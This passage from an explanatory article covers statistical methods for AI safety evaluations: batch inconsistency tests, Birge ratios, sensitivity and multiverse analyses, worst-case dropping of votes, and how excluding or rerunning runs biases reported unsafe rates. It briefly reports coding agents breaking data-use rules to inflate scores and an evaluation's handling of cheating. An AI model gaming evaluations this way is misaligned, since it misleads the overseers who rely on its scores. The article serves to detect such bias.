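With very large samples, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If two batches of 25,000 runs have unsafe rates of 2.0% and 2.4%, the difference is about three standard errors, but few people would change a safety decision because of it. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* points out, in the context of medical studies, that neither Q nor I-squared takes decision thresholds into account. Evaluators can account for thresholds by checking whether the batches fall on the same side of a red line.

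### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

A hierarchical model accounts for both repeated runs and differences between batches. Each task or batch has its own rate, drawn from a common distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. Each batch's estimate then moves towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. In the four-batch example, most of the variation between batches is real, so the estimates would move only slightly, from 10% to about 9.4% for the fourth batch and from 2.0% to about 2.2% for the first.

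AI researchers have begun to use these statistical models. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work the institute published in February 2026, fitted them to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic questions. They answered each table problem fairly consistently but did better on some problems than others. They were less consistent on each logic question, but their results varied less between questions. Repeated runs therefore matter more for the logic questions, which an evaluator could not tell from the two averages alone.

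*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses a hierarchical model to account for similarity between prompts, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses one to decide when an evaluation has enough runs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Its researchers fitted statistical models with and without a shared distribution across five tasks, compared how well each predicted held-out data, and chose a hierarchical one. They also simulated results from it to estimate how much the language model helped.

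These methods are mainly for estimating performance or reducing the number of runs, not for deciding whether a batch belongs with the others. NIST says that AI evaluators do not commonly use this family of models, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no uncertainty as part of the status quo. A developer that published even a chi-squared test across its batches would give readers more than they usually get.

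### Why a disagreement does not justify an exclusion

None of these tests shows which results are wrong. The chi-squared total would be the same whether the faulty batches were the three with 5, 6 and 4 unsafe outcomes or the one with 25. The model might have recognised the first three batches as tests and behaved well, while the fourth used more realistic scenarios and was therefore the best evidence in the evaluation. Alternatively, the fourth might have run on a degraded copy of the model, which could be grounds for excluding it.

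The majority can be wrong, because three batches that share a fault will agree with each other. The 2004 edition of particle physicists' standard reference work, in a passage quoted by Science 2.0, warns that it is "not infrequent" for the main body of data to be wrong and the outlying value right. Handley and Lemos write that when R is far below 1, there may be a problem with either dataset, with both, or with the model that connects them.

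A significant test result is therefore a reason to investigate. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with measurements collected from scientific papers, treats a large Birge ratio as a signal to check whether a group mixes two conditions before anyone calls a value wrong. Evaluators can do the same by listing everything that changed between the third and fourth batches, such as the host, prompts, tools and grader. They can then run the same tasks under both sets of conditions, in shuffled order, changing one thing at a time. If the higher rate appears only with the new prompts, for instance, both rates may be correct because the model behaves worse with those prompts.

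### Keeping every result and widening the uncertainty

An investigation may not find why results disagree. Metrologists and particle physicists often face this problem when laboratories disagree about a physical constant, and they have a way to keep every result while acknowledging the disagreement.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average doesn't account for disagreement between the measurements. In an example from *Errors on Errors* (Cowan, 2025), measurements of 9 ± 1 and 11 ± 1 average to 10 ± 0.71, and so do 5 ± 1 and 15 ± 1, although the second pair can hardly both be right. The four batches have the same problem. Treating them as 1,000 independent runs with one rate gives 4.0% with a standard error of 0.6 points and a 95% interval from 2.8% to 5.2%, which excludes the rate of every batch.

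Almost a century ago, the physicist Raymond Birge proposed a remedy that multiplies the uncertainties by the Birge ratio and leaves the average unchanged. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, describe this as a pillar of the methods used by the Particle Data Group, which compiles the properties of particles, and by the task group that recommends values for the fundamental constants. With a ratio of 3.2, the standard error grows from 0.6 to 2.0 points and the interval runs from about 0.1% to 7.9%. A developer with a red line at 6% could support a claim to be below it with the original interval but not with the wider one.

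Even that interval is too narrow when there are only four batches, because the ratio itself is uncertain. Trassinelli and Maxton's Bayesian version multiplies the standard error by a further √((n − 1) / (n − 3)), where *n* is the number of results, which is 1.7 for four batches.

| Method | Average unsafe rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the batches share one rate | 4.0% | 0.6 points |
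| Multiply by the Birge ratio | 4.0% | 2.0 points |
| Bayesian version of the Birge ratio | 4.0% | 3.5 points |
| Method that tolerates outliers | 2.2% | 1.3 points |

Medical researchers usually prefer a random-effects model, which adds the same extra variance to every result, whereas the Birge method multiplies all the uncertainties by one factor. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026) calls the extra variance "dark uncertainty" because it covers errors whose source nobody has identified. The two methods give the same answer when all the batches are the same size, as they are here. When the sizes differ, a very large batch keeps most of its influence under the Birge method, but the random-effects model reduces it. Simulations in *Bayesian model selection* (2021) favour random effects when the analyst is unsure which model is right. The random-effects 95% intervals still contained the true value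 about 95% of the time when the data came from the Birge model, but the Birge intervals did far worse when the data came from the random-effects model.

The method in the last row of the table comes from Trassinelli and Maxton, who treat every stated uncertainty as a minimum. A result far from the others then has little effect on the average. In their simulated data with a true value of 1 and one bad measurement, the Birge method gave 1.166 ± 0.054 and theirs gave 1.018 ± 0.047. This helps if the outlier is a mistake, but in a safety evaluation it can have nearly the same effect as removing the fourth batch. It lowers the reported rate from 4.0% to 2.2% without anyone recording an exclusion.

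The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) leaves measurements out of its averages for several reasons, including clear inconsistency with results that appear more reliable. It notes that the criterion for "more reliable" is sometimes quite subjective. The excluded measurements usually remain in the listings, marked as unused.

A widened interval around 4% still describes only the average over conditions like those in the four batches, in equal proportions. If the fourth batch differed because its prompts were in another language, people who use that language would face a rate of about 10%, which is outside even the interval from Birge's method.

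## Repeating the analysis without the discrepant results

Even if evaluators never learn why one batch disagrees with the others, they can measure how much it affects the results by repeating the analysis without it and comparing the two sets of figures. This is a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether a conclusion holds under other defensible choices. The headline figure still comes from the primary analysis, which the evaluators named in advance.

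The evaluators first state which runs they are excluding and why, precisely enough for someone else to find the same runs in the logs. For example, they write "all runs that used the second version of the prompts" rather than "the odd runs from May", which is too vague. They then apply that definition to every batch and exclude any other runs that used the second version.

Next, they recompute every headline figure, including the intervals and any comparison with an earlier model, because an exclusion can change some figures and not others. They publish the figures with and without the excluded results side by side, along with the counts, and say whether the conclusion changes. If the figures based on all the results appear only in an appendix, most readers will not see them.

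Krishnamachari gives similar advice for engineering experiments. Researchers should report how many runs they excluded and why, and present results with and without those runs if the exclusion materially changes the headline number. They should never exclude a run because of its value on the measured outcome. This last rule is hard to follow with a discrepant batch, since researchers usually notice the batch because of its unsafe rate.

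### Leaving out one batch at a time

The four batches of 250 runs from the earlier example had 5, 6, 4 and 25 unsafe outcomes. Suppose the developer has set a limit of 3% on the observed unsafe rate. The evaluators can drop each batch in turn and check the remaining runs against the limit.

| Batches included | Unsafe outcomes | Runs | Rate | Within the 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% | No |
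| Without batch 1 | 35 | 750 | 4.7% | No |
| Without batch 2 | 34 | 750 | 4.5% | No |
| Without batch 3 | 36 | 750 | 4.8% | No |
| Without batch 4 | 15 | 750 | 2.0% | Yes |

The model meets the limit only if the fourth batch is excluded. Even then, the 95% interval for the remaining 750 runs is about 1.1% to 3.3%, so a developer whose limit applied to the true rate could not be confident that the model met it.

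The other three batches agree very well once the fourth is removed, but this does not confirm that the fourth was faulty. Removing the result furthest from the others nearly always improves the agreement, whether or not anything was wrong with it. Suppose instead that the four batches had 7, 9, 10 and 14 unsafe outcomes, which is no more variation than chance would often produce (p = 0.44). Dropping the batch with 14 still raises the p-value to 0.76, and it lowers the unsafe rate from 4.0% to 3.5%. If agreement were the goal, the evaluators could keep only the fourth batch of the original example, which would leave no other batch to differ from it and give a reported rate of 10%.

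The justification for removing a batch must therefore come from evidence other than the counts, such as a log showing that the host served a degraded model.

Dropping one batch at a time can also miss a problem that two batches share. If the counts were 5, 6, 25 and 25, the overall rate would be 6.1%. Removing either of the last two batches would lower it only to 4.8%, but removing both would lower it to 2.2%. Evaluators who suspect a common cause, such as a new host that served both batches, should remove all the results it affected together.

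### The smallest removal that reverses a conclusion

Leaving out batches tests only the groupings that the evaluators thought of. Worst-case dropping is a search for the smallest set of individual results, regardless of grouping, whose removal would reverse the conclusion.

For a simple rate, no search is necessary, because removing unsafe runs lowers the rate fastest. If 40 of 1,000 runs have unsafe outcomes, removing 11 of those 40 brings the rate below 3% (29 out of 989, or 2.9%). The conclusion that the model exceeds a 3% limit therefore depends on about 1% of the runs.

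The opposite conclusion looks much more robust by this measure. If the evaluators had only the first three batches, with a rate of 2.0%, they would have to remove 251 safe runs to push it above 3%. But if they had wrongly scored just eight unsafe runs as safe, the correct rate would be 3.1%. When misconduct is rare, evaluators testing a reassuring result should therefore check how many score changes would overturn it, as well as how many removals.

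The search becomes difficult when the conclusion comes from a fitted model, because each result then affects several estimates together. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, carried out such a search on rankings of language models. Their main example was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score θ and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at

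1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The dataset contained 57,477 votes. Finding the smallest set by brute force would have required refitting the ranking for about 1.65 billion pairs of votes, and then for more than 30 trillion sets of three.

They avoided this with an influence approximation. Each vote has a weight of 1 in the original analysis, and removing it means lowering the weight to 0. Calculus shows how fast the gap between two language models' scores would start to change if a vote's weight changed slightly. If *d* stands for that rate of change, then

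gap after removal ≈ gap before removal − sum of *d* over the removed votes

Because the effects simply add up, the most damaging set of any given size consists of the votes with the largest values of *d*, so the computer can sort the votes instead of searching through combinations. Surprising votes tend to rank highest. For example, if a language model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, one loss to that opponent affects its score 19 times as much as one win.

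After finding a candidate set, Huang and colleagues removed it and refitted the whole ranking exactly. They started with the closest pairs of language models and stopped when a ranking changed. The procedure took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

Removing two votes, or 0.00348% of the total, changed which model ranked first in Chatbot Arena. The table compares this with four other datasets of human votes. For the last column, the researchers removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times and counted how often the same model stayed first.

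| Dataset | Votes | Removals that changed the leader | Share of votes | Same leader after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.00348% | 77% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 100% |

In Chatbot Arena, removing about 575 random votes usually left the leader in place, but removing two chosen votes did not. Random removal simulates accidents unrelated to the results, such as a lost log file. Worst-case removal shows how much someone could change the outcome by choosing what to drop, or how much a few errors could distort it if they all affected the most influential results.

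Removing the two votes swapped the ranks of two preview versions of GPT-4, although Huang and colleagues contradict themselves on which one led originally. In both votes, one of these versions lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. The researchers had GPT-5.1 predict which answer a typical user would prefer, and it chose GPT-4's both times. A vote is not invalid just because most people would have voted differently, though an analyst could easily call these two mistakes on that basis. The researchers examined these votes only because the votes decided the ranking.

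This is partly because the two leaders were almost tied. When the researchers excluded every comparison involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63, still only 0.1% of the total. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. It also covered only six language models, so its leaders may have been further apart.

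Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that uses confidence intervals, in which a model places below another only if their intervals don't overlap. Removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. An interval describes how much the scores would vary if the site collected a new sample of votes, whereas worst-case dropping measures how much the conclusion depends on a few votes in the existing sample.

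The method can prove that a conclusion is fragile, because the final refit is exact, but it can't prove that a conclusion is robust. The approximation adds up the separate effects of individual votes, so it can miss a group of votes that have a large effect together but little effect individually.

Huang and colleagues studied popularity, not safety, but evaluators could run the same search on any fitted result. One example is METR's time horizon, which changed from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated cheating. The number of removals is most informative when compared with the number of results that could plausibly be wrong. If removing 11 runs out of 1,000 reverses a conclusion, and a check of the grader suggests that it misjudges 2% of runs, the evaluators should read the 11 transcripts before relying on the conclusion, and keep the runs if they find nothing wrong.

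### An exclusion that left the averages alone

Excluding results sometimes changes very little. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how much a coding agent's work varies when it repeats the same job. The agent started with a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and edited the code to improve the predictions. The researchers scored the finished program on a million flights the agent had never seen, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of the six pairings of three agents and two language models 52 times, for 312 runs in total.

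Ten runs broke the rules on using data. Five trained their program on a labelled file that the agents were supposed to use only for checking progress. The other five calculated some of the program's inputs from the whole batch of flights it was predicting, so that each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. The researchers recalculated their results with neither group excluded, with each group excluded on its own, and with both excluded.

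| Excluded runs | Runs left | Gap between highest and lowest pairing average | Typical spread within a pairing (standard deviation) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 312 | 0.0098 | 0.0133 | 0.8293 |
| Trained on the labelled file | 307 | 0.0098 | 0.0111 | 0.8036 |
| Used the whole batch | 307 | 0.0095 | 0.0117 | 0.8293 |
| Both kinds | 302 | 0.0095 | 0.0107 | 0.7695 |

The main conclusion holds in every row: identical runs differ from one another by more than the pairings do on average. The best score, however, depends on the exclusions, because the ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Excluding all ten reduces the largest improvement over the original program's score of 0.7148 from 0.1145 to 0.0547.

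The order of the pairings changes as well. With every run included, the agent Hermes, paired with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, has the highest average (0.7459, against 0.7455 for the agent pi with the same language model). Without the ten runs, pi leads by 0.7456 to 0.7441. Fifty-two runs of each are too few to settle such small differences, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not claim to have ranked the pairings reliably. But a company that published the same data as a league table would name a different winner depending on the exclusion rule, even though the gap between first and last place hardly moved. Evaluators therefore need to recompute every figure they intend to report.

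### Moving the cut-off in a memorisation screen

Some exclusion rules depend on a score instead of a yes-or-no fact, so evaluators have to choose a cutoff. Anthropic faced this problem in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on three versions of SWE-bench, whose tasks come from public software projects. Both the tasks and their solutions could have been in the training data, so the improvement might have come from memorization.

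Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the official one and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution was memorised. Identical code counted as evidence if there were other ways to write it, and so did matching distinctive comments. Anthropic told the model to discount similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. A second, rule-based check looked for long stretches of identical comments.

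Anthropic applied both checks to every run by every model in the comparison. If either check flagged even one run, Anthropic removed the task for all the models, so they were all compared on the same tasks. It described this as conservative towards Mythos Preview, because it also removed tasks that only an older model might have memorised. That description is questionable, because removing a task that an older model solved from memory takes away one of that model's successes, which can widen the newer model's lead.

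Anthropic recalculated the pass rates at every cut-off from the strictest to the most lenient. At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each version of the benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual, so at least 6 points remained on each. According to Anthropic, a substantial lead persisted across the whole range, although the results became unstable at the strictest cut-offs, where fewer than about 30 tasks were left.

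The curves also contained some evidence of memorisation. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and put suspicious tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic acknowledged that this would be expected if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve. A single filtered score would not have shown this pattern.

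Moving the cut-off shows whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off chosen, but not whether the detector works. If Mythos Preview had memorised solutions and reworded them, those solutions could have received low memorisation scores and passed even a strict filter. In *anthropic-error*, GitHub user kmdupr33 coded an artificial example in which the newer model starts with the older model's results and solves half of the tasks that the older one failed. Each of these extra successes has a raised memorisation score. The newer model leads by 10 points on average before filtering, and would still lead by about 4.5 under Anthropic's rule with a cut-off of 0.7.

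A lead that survives at one cut-off is therefore weak evidence against memorisation. But in the artificial example, the lead falls below one point at a cut-off of 0.3, whereas Anthropic reported a substantial lead at every setting. Anthropic also pointed to similar gains on internal tests that were not in any training data. Readers can't check those tests, but the tests address the possibility that the detector missed some memorisation, which no cut-off can do.

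Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, in its training data. It rewrote 100 items rather than filtering the set, changing the correct answers but keeping the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, which would be surprising if they had relied heavily on remembered answers.

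Anthropic could not easily rewrite a third set, MMMU-Pro, and left its results out of the system card. It disclosed and explained the omission, but readers have neither a full score nor a filtered one, so they cannot judge how much the exclusion mattered.

### Running every defensible combination of rules

Evaluators usually make several choices about exclusion, and the effect of one can depend on the others. They can list the defensible options for each choice, run the analysis under every combination and publish all the results. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can usually work through quickly if the evaluators only have to recount existing scores.

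Suppose the evaluators of the four batches face two further choices. Fifty runs crashed before the model did anything unsafe, 30 of them in the fourth batch, and the evaluators can count them as safe or exclude them. Reviewers dispute eight of the 40 unsafe verdicts, five of them in the fourth batch, and the evaluators can count all eight as unsafe or all eight as safe. Together with the decision about the fourth batch, these choices give eight possible analyses.

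| Crashed runs | Disputed verdicts | Rate with batch 4 | Rate without batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | Unsafe | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Count as safe | Safe | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Exclude | Unsafe | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Exclude | Safe | 3.4% | 1.6% |

The rate exceeds the 3% limit in every analysis that includes the fourth batch and in no others. The other two choices change the rate but not whether it exceeds the limit, so the evaluators know to concentrate their investigation on the fourth batch.

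Reporting that the model passed in half of the analyses, as if each were separate evidence, would be a mistake. All eight use the same runs, and the proportion depends on which options someone chose to list. If the developer added two more rules that also removed the fourth batch, the model would pass in 12 of 16 analyses with no new runs.

Running the analysis under every defensible rule still requires someone to judge which rules are defensible. In the flight-delay study, one agent trained a program to tell the progress-checking file from the training file and used the result to weight the training flights. It did not use the labels, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted the run as compliant, but they called it borderline. They also published a simpler screen that they chose not to use, which would have flagged any run that scored much better on the file the agent could see than on the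 hidden flights. That screen would have excluded two compliant runs and missed two that had trained on the labels. Another team might have listed it as a defensible rule before discovering these errors.

Choosing the list of rules after seeing the scores has the same problem as picking a subset because it looks odd. Krishnamachari recommends committing to choices beforehand and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones. For a multiverse analysis, this means fixing the list of options before anyone sees the scores. If the evaluators add an option later, they can label it as an addition and show the results with and without it.

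### Agreement, partial change and reversal

If every version of the analysis supports the same conclusion, the evaluators can say that the conclusion does not depend on the exclusions they tried. The conclusion could still be wrong if all the versions share a fault, such as a grader that overlooks subtle misconduct in every batch.

Often the conclusion still holds but some figures change, as in the flight-delay study, where the averages held up but the best score changed. The evaluators should then say which claims still hold. A large change can matter even if the model stays on the same side of a limit. If an exclusion lowers an unsafe rate from 2.9% to 0.5%, both figures meet a 3% limit, but only the second is well below it.

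An exclusion that reverses the conclusion can still be justified, depending on the reason for it. Removing half the tasks from τ-Bench Airline nearly doubled the average score, but it was reasonable because anyone could compare the faulty answer keys with the airline's policy. The evaluators of the four batches have no such evidence. They can say that the model meets the 3% limit only if the fourth batch is invalid, and that they have not shown it to be invalid. Until they do, or until new runs under the same conditions give a lower rate, the developer shouldn't claim that the model meets the limit.

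## How exclusion biases the reported rate of unsafe behaviour

The evaluators of the four batches could compare the unsafe rate with and without the disputed runs, but readers of a safety profile usually see only the rate after exclusion. That rate is too low if the evaluators removed a larger share of the unsafe runs than of the safe ones, and too high if they did the reverse.

### A formula for the bias

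Suppose an evaluation has *N* valid runs and the model behaves unsafely in a fraction *r* of them. The evaluators exclude a share *a* of the unsafe runs and a share *b* of the safe runs. They have *Nr*(1 − *a*) unsafe runs and *N*(1 − *r*)(1 − *b*) safe runs left. When they divide the unsafe runs by the total, *N* cancels:

reported rate = r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − b)]

The bias is easier to see in the odds, the number of unsafe runs for every safe one. The true odds are *r* / (1 − *r*), and exclusion multiplies them by (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*). This factor is 1 only if *a* equals *b*, so unless the model is always safe or always unsafe, the reported rate is correct only if the evaluators exclude the same share of unsafe and safe runs. The formula also applies to capability evaluations, with successes in place of unsafe runs.

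If 20 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, the true rate is 2%. Excluding half of the unsafe runs and 5% of the safe ones leaves 10 unsafe and 931 safe runs, so the reported rate is 10 out of 941, or 1.06%. The table compares this with other exclusions from the same 1,000 runs.

| Unsafe runs excluded (*a*) | Safe runs excluded (*b*) | Unsafe runs left | Safe runs left | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
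| 5% | 5% | 19 | 931 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 931 | 1.06% |
| 100% | 5% | 0 | 931 | 0% |
| 5% | 50% | 19 | 490 | 3.7% |
| 0% | 100% | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The evaluators lowered the unsafe rate from 2% to 1.06% by excluding only 59 runs. A reader who knew that 5.9% of the runs were missing would probably not guess that this had almost halved the rate. The reader could see the effect from the outcomes of the excluded runs, since 10 of the 59 (17%) were unsafe, compared with 1.1% of the rest. If the evaluators had picked 59 runs at random, they would have expected to remove about one unsafe run, and the chance of removing ten or more would have been about 3 in 100 million.

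Exclusion can bias two models' reported rates without biasing a comparison of their odds. If a second model is unsafe in 40 of 1,000 runs and the evaluators again exclude 50% of unsafe runs and 5% of safe ones, its reported rate falls from 4% to 2.1%. Its odds of unsafe behaviour are still 2.04 times the first model's, because the exclusions multiply both models' odds by the same factor. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* gives the general rule for logistic regression, a method that compares odds. Dropping incomplete cases doesn't bias the comparison if their incompleteness depends only on the outcome, but it generally does if it depends on both the outcome and the group.

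A developer could therefore be right that its new model has half the old model's rate of unsafe behaviour while understating both rates. An accurate comparison doesn't help if a red line applies to the rate itself. The comparison is also wrong if reviewers look harder for faults in the new model's unsafe runs than in the old model's.

### Why the reason for a missing run matters

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, a typology that *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* traces to Rubin. The kind of missing data determines whether evaluators can correct the reported rate of unsafe behaviour.

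Data are missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the question under study. For example, evaluators might assign runs to servers at random and then lose the runs on one server in a power cut. On average, *a* then equals *b*, so the rate stays unbiased, though it is less precise.

Data are called "missing at random", rather misleadingly, if the loss is related to the outcome only through facts that the evaluators recorded. Suppose that 800 runs are in English, with 8 unsafe, and 200 are in Swahili, with 12 unsafe, so the overall rate is 2%. A hosting fault then destroys half of the Swahili runs, regardless of what the model did in them. The evaluators are left with 14 unsafe runs out of 900, or 1.6%. They can correct this by counting each surviving Swahili run twice, which brings the figures back to 20 out of 1,000. This method, called inverse probability weighting,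 weights each run by one divided by its chance of surviving.

Data are "missing not at random" if the loss depends on the outcome itself, even among runs that are alike in every recorded respect. A hosting company might filter out replies that contain instructions for making weapons and return an error message instead. An evaluator who mistook these errors for connection problems would exclude exactly the runs in which the model had complied. Weighting by language or task can't correct the resulting bias, because the blocked replies came from the same languages and tasks as the others. The evaluators would have to repeat the runs without the filter, or work out how bad the missing results could be.

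*Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* deals with patients whose outcomes are unavailable. Evaluators often have more information than medical researchers do. When they exclude a run because a tool malfunctioned, they usually still have the transcript, so they can count how many of the excluded runs were unsafe and calculate *a* and *b* directly.

If the outcomes are unavailable, evaluators can at least check whether the losses differ between test conditions. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) examines housing recommendations by language models and varies the cues about the user's identity. Of 6,840 attempted calls, 209 returned nothing the software could read. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 4.74% of calls were lost when the request contained no identity cue and 2.37% when it contained one of two names. A chi-squared test across all four conditions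 gave p = 0.007, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences. The researchers had already changed their procedure during the pilot because of this problem, but the change only reduced it.

Such a test can't show what the lost answers would have been. The researchers therefore recalculated each comparison twice, first filling in the failed calls with the values that would most increase the difference, then with those that would most reduce it.

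### The best and worst cases for missing runs

Evaluators can do the same for the 1,000-run example. If nobody knows the outcomes of the 59 excluded runs, the true rate in these runs must lie between 1.0% (10 unsafe runs out of 1,000, if all 59 were safe) and 6.9% (69 out of 1,000, if all 59 were unsafe). The gap between the bounds always equals the share of runs excluded, here 5.9 percentage points. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

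A 3% limit falls between these bounds, so they don't settle whether the model meets it. The model exceeds the limit only if at least 21 of the 59 missing runs were unsafe, or 36%, compared with 1.1% of the runs that remain. A rate that high is implausible if the runs were lost in a power cut, but plausible if a filter blocked them for harmful content.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, shows how much a result can depend on how missing outputs are treated. In the components of one experiment that the researchers checked, 28% of calls to model providers failed. The main result is that a measure of failure, in subjects where the models are weak, fell between two test conditions. The fall is 72.9% if missing outputs are left out and 55.5% if they are counted as incorrect. Under a moderate assumption that the losses depended on the outcome, it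 could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%. The measure falls in every case, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. Inverse probability weighting also gave 72.9%, but this offers little reassurance because the weights use only recorded facts.

An average over several models can hide large differences in how often each model's responses were unreadable. In *AMEL* (2026), which tests whether earlier messages influence a language model's judgements, 7.09% of 84,088 responses were unreadable, but the rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of the study added DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had four unreadable responses out of 8,190. This lowered the overall rate from 7.85% to 7.09%, although the other models' results did not change. Bounds for a safety claim about one model should therefore use that model's own rate of unreadable responses.

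*AMEL* also includes worst-case calculations but calls both extremes implausible, because every unreadable response would have to push the result in the same direction. This objection is fair when the responses failed for many unrelated reasons, but weaker in a safety evaluation, where one content filter could remove many unsafe replies and hardly any safe ones.

Some researchers fill in missing results with a fixed value, and the right value depends on what the test is for. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every refusal, unreadable answer and missing item as wrong, so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. This rule is strict in an exam but lenient in a test for dangerous capabilities, where wrong answers make a model look safer. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in language models, excludes refusals,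 then checks the results by replacing each refusal with the most common response to the same item. If evaluators used this check for rare misconduct, the most common response would nearly always be safe, so they would be reporting the lower bound on the rate of misconduct.

### Removing one unsafe run from 300

When unsafe behaviour is rare, excluding a single run can change what a developer is able to claim. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in one of 300 runs. The evaluators want a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is the true rate *p* at which they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing so few unsafe runs. They find it by solving

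(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no unsafe runs and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 1.6%. If the evaluators exclude the unsafe run, they have 299 safe runs and solve

(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

which gives 1.0%. Without the exclusion, they would need about 470 runs with only one unsafe outcome to reach the same limit. Removing one run therefore does as much for the developer as about 170 additional safe runs. It also lets the developer write that the behaviour never occurred.

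Pass-or-fail rules make the bias from exclusion worse. If a standard requires 300 runs without an unsafe outcome, a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If reviewers exclude half of the unsafe runs, the chance rises to 22%. If they exclude 80%, it rises to 55%.

### How bias arises in good faith

The formula shows how far a rate can shift when reviewers check unsafe runs more closely than safe ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, and that a fifth of both the safe and unsafe runs contain a fault that would justify exclusion. Reviewers read the unsafe transcripts closely and find all four faulty ones, but they skim the safe transcripts and catch only a tenth of the faulty ones. They therefore exclude 20% of the unsafe runs and 2% of the safe ones, which lowers the reported rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. An auditor who checked only the excluded runs would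 miss this bias, because each exclusion is justified.

Rerunning has a stronger effect if it continues until the model acts safely. A model that acts unsafely in 10% of runs does so three times in a row 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who reran each unsafe test up to twice, stopping at the first safe result, and recorded only the last run would report a rate of 0.1% instead of 10%. The number of results would still match the number of tests, so readers could not tell from the total that runs had been discarded.

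Bias can also come from choosing an exclusion rule after seeing the results. Krishnamachari describes this using the statisticians Gelman and Loken's phrase, the "garden of forking paths". An analyst who runs only one test and reports it faithfully can still introduce this bias if different data would have led them to choose a different cut-off or subset. The analyst then had more ways to reach a favourable result than the single test suggests.

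Dropping outliers is a common example. Suppose a developer compares an old and a new model that are equally safe, using four equal batches of runs for each. If the developer keeps every batch, the statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the new model is safer. The table shows how this false-positive rate changes if the developer drops batches after seeing their results, then applies the test as if the remaining batches were the only ones run. The calculation assumes that the batch rates are normally distributed with a known standard deviation.

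| Batches dropped | Chance of wrongly declaring the new model safer |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The worst batch of each model | 4% |
| The worst batch of the new model | 10% |
| The worst batch of the new model and the best of the old | 19% |

Dropping the worst batch of each model makes both look safer than they are but doesn't favour the new model. Dropping only the new model's worst batch doubles the chance of a false claim. The developer may sincerely believe the batch looked odd, because the worst of four batches often looks odd.

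Reporting only the most favourable of several complete sets of results has a similar effect. If evaluators try five prompt formats, with 300 runs each and a true unsafe rate of 2% in every format, the lowest of the five rates will average about 1.1%. Evaluators who report only the format with the lowest rate will therefore understate the risk by almost half on average, even if they include all of its runs.

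### The heart attacks missing from the VIGOR trial

The VIGOR trial is a well-documented case of missing safety results in medicine. It compared rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial mainly compared damage to the stomach and gut, but the researchers also monitored heart attacks and strokes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, but the data it had received were missing three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group.

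In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) published the figures with and without the three events, and separated patients for whom doctors would recommend aspirin from the rest.

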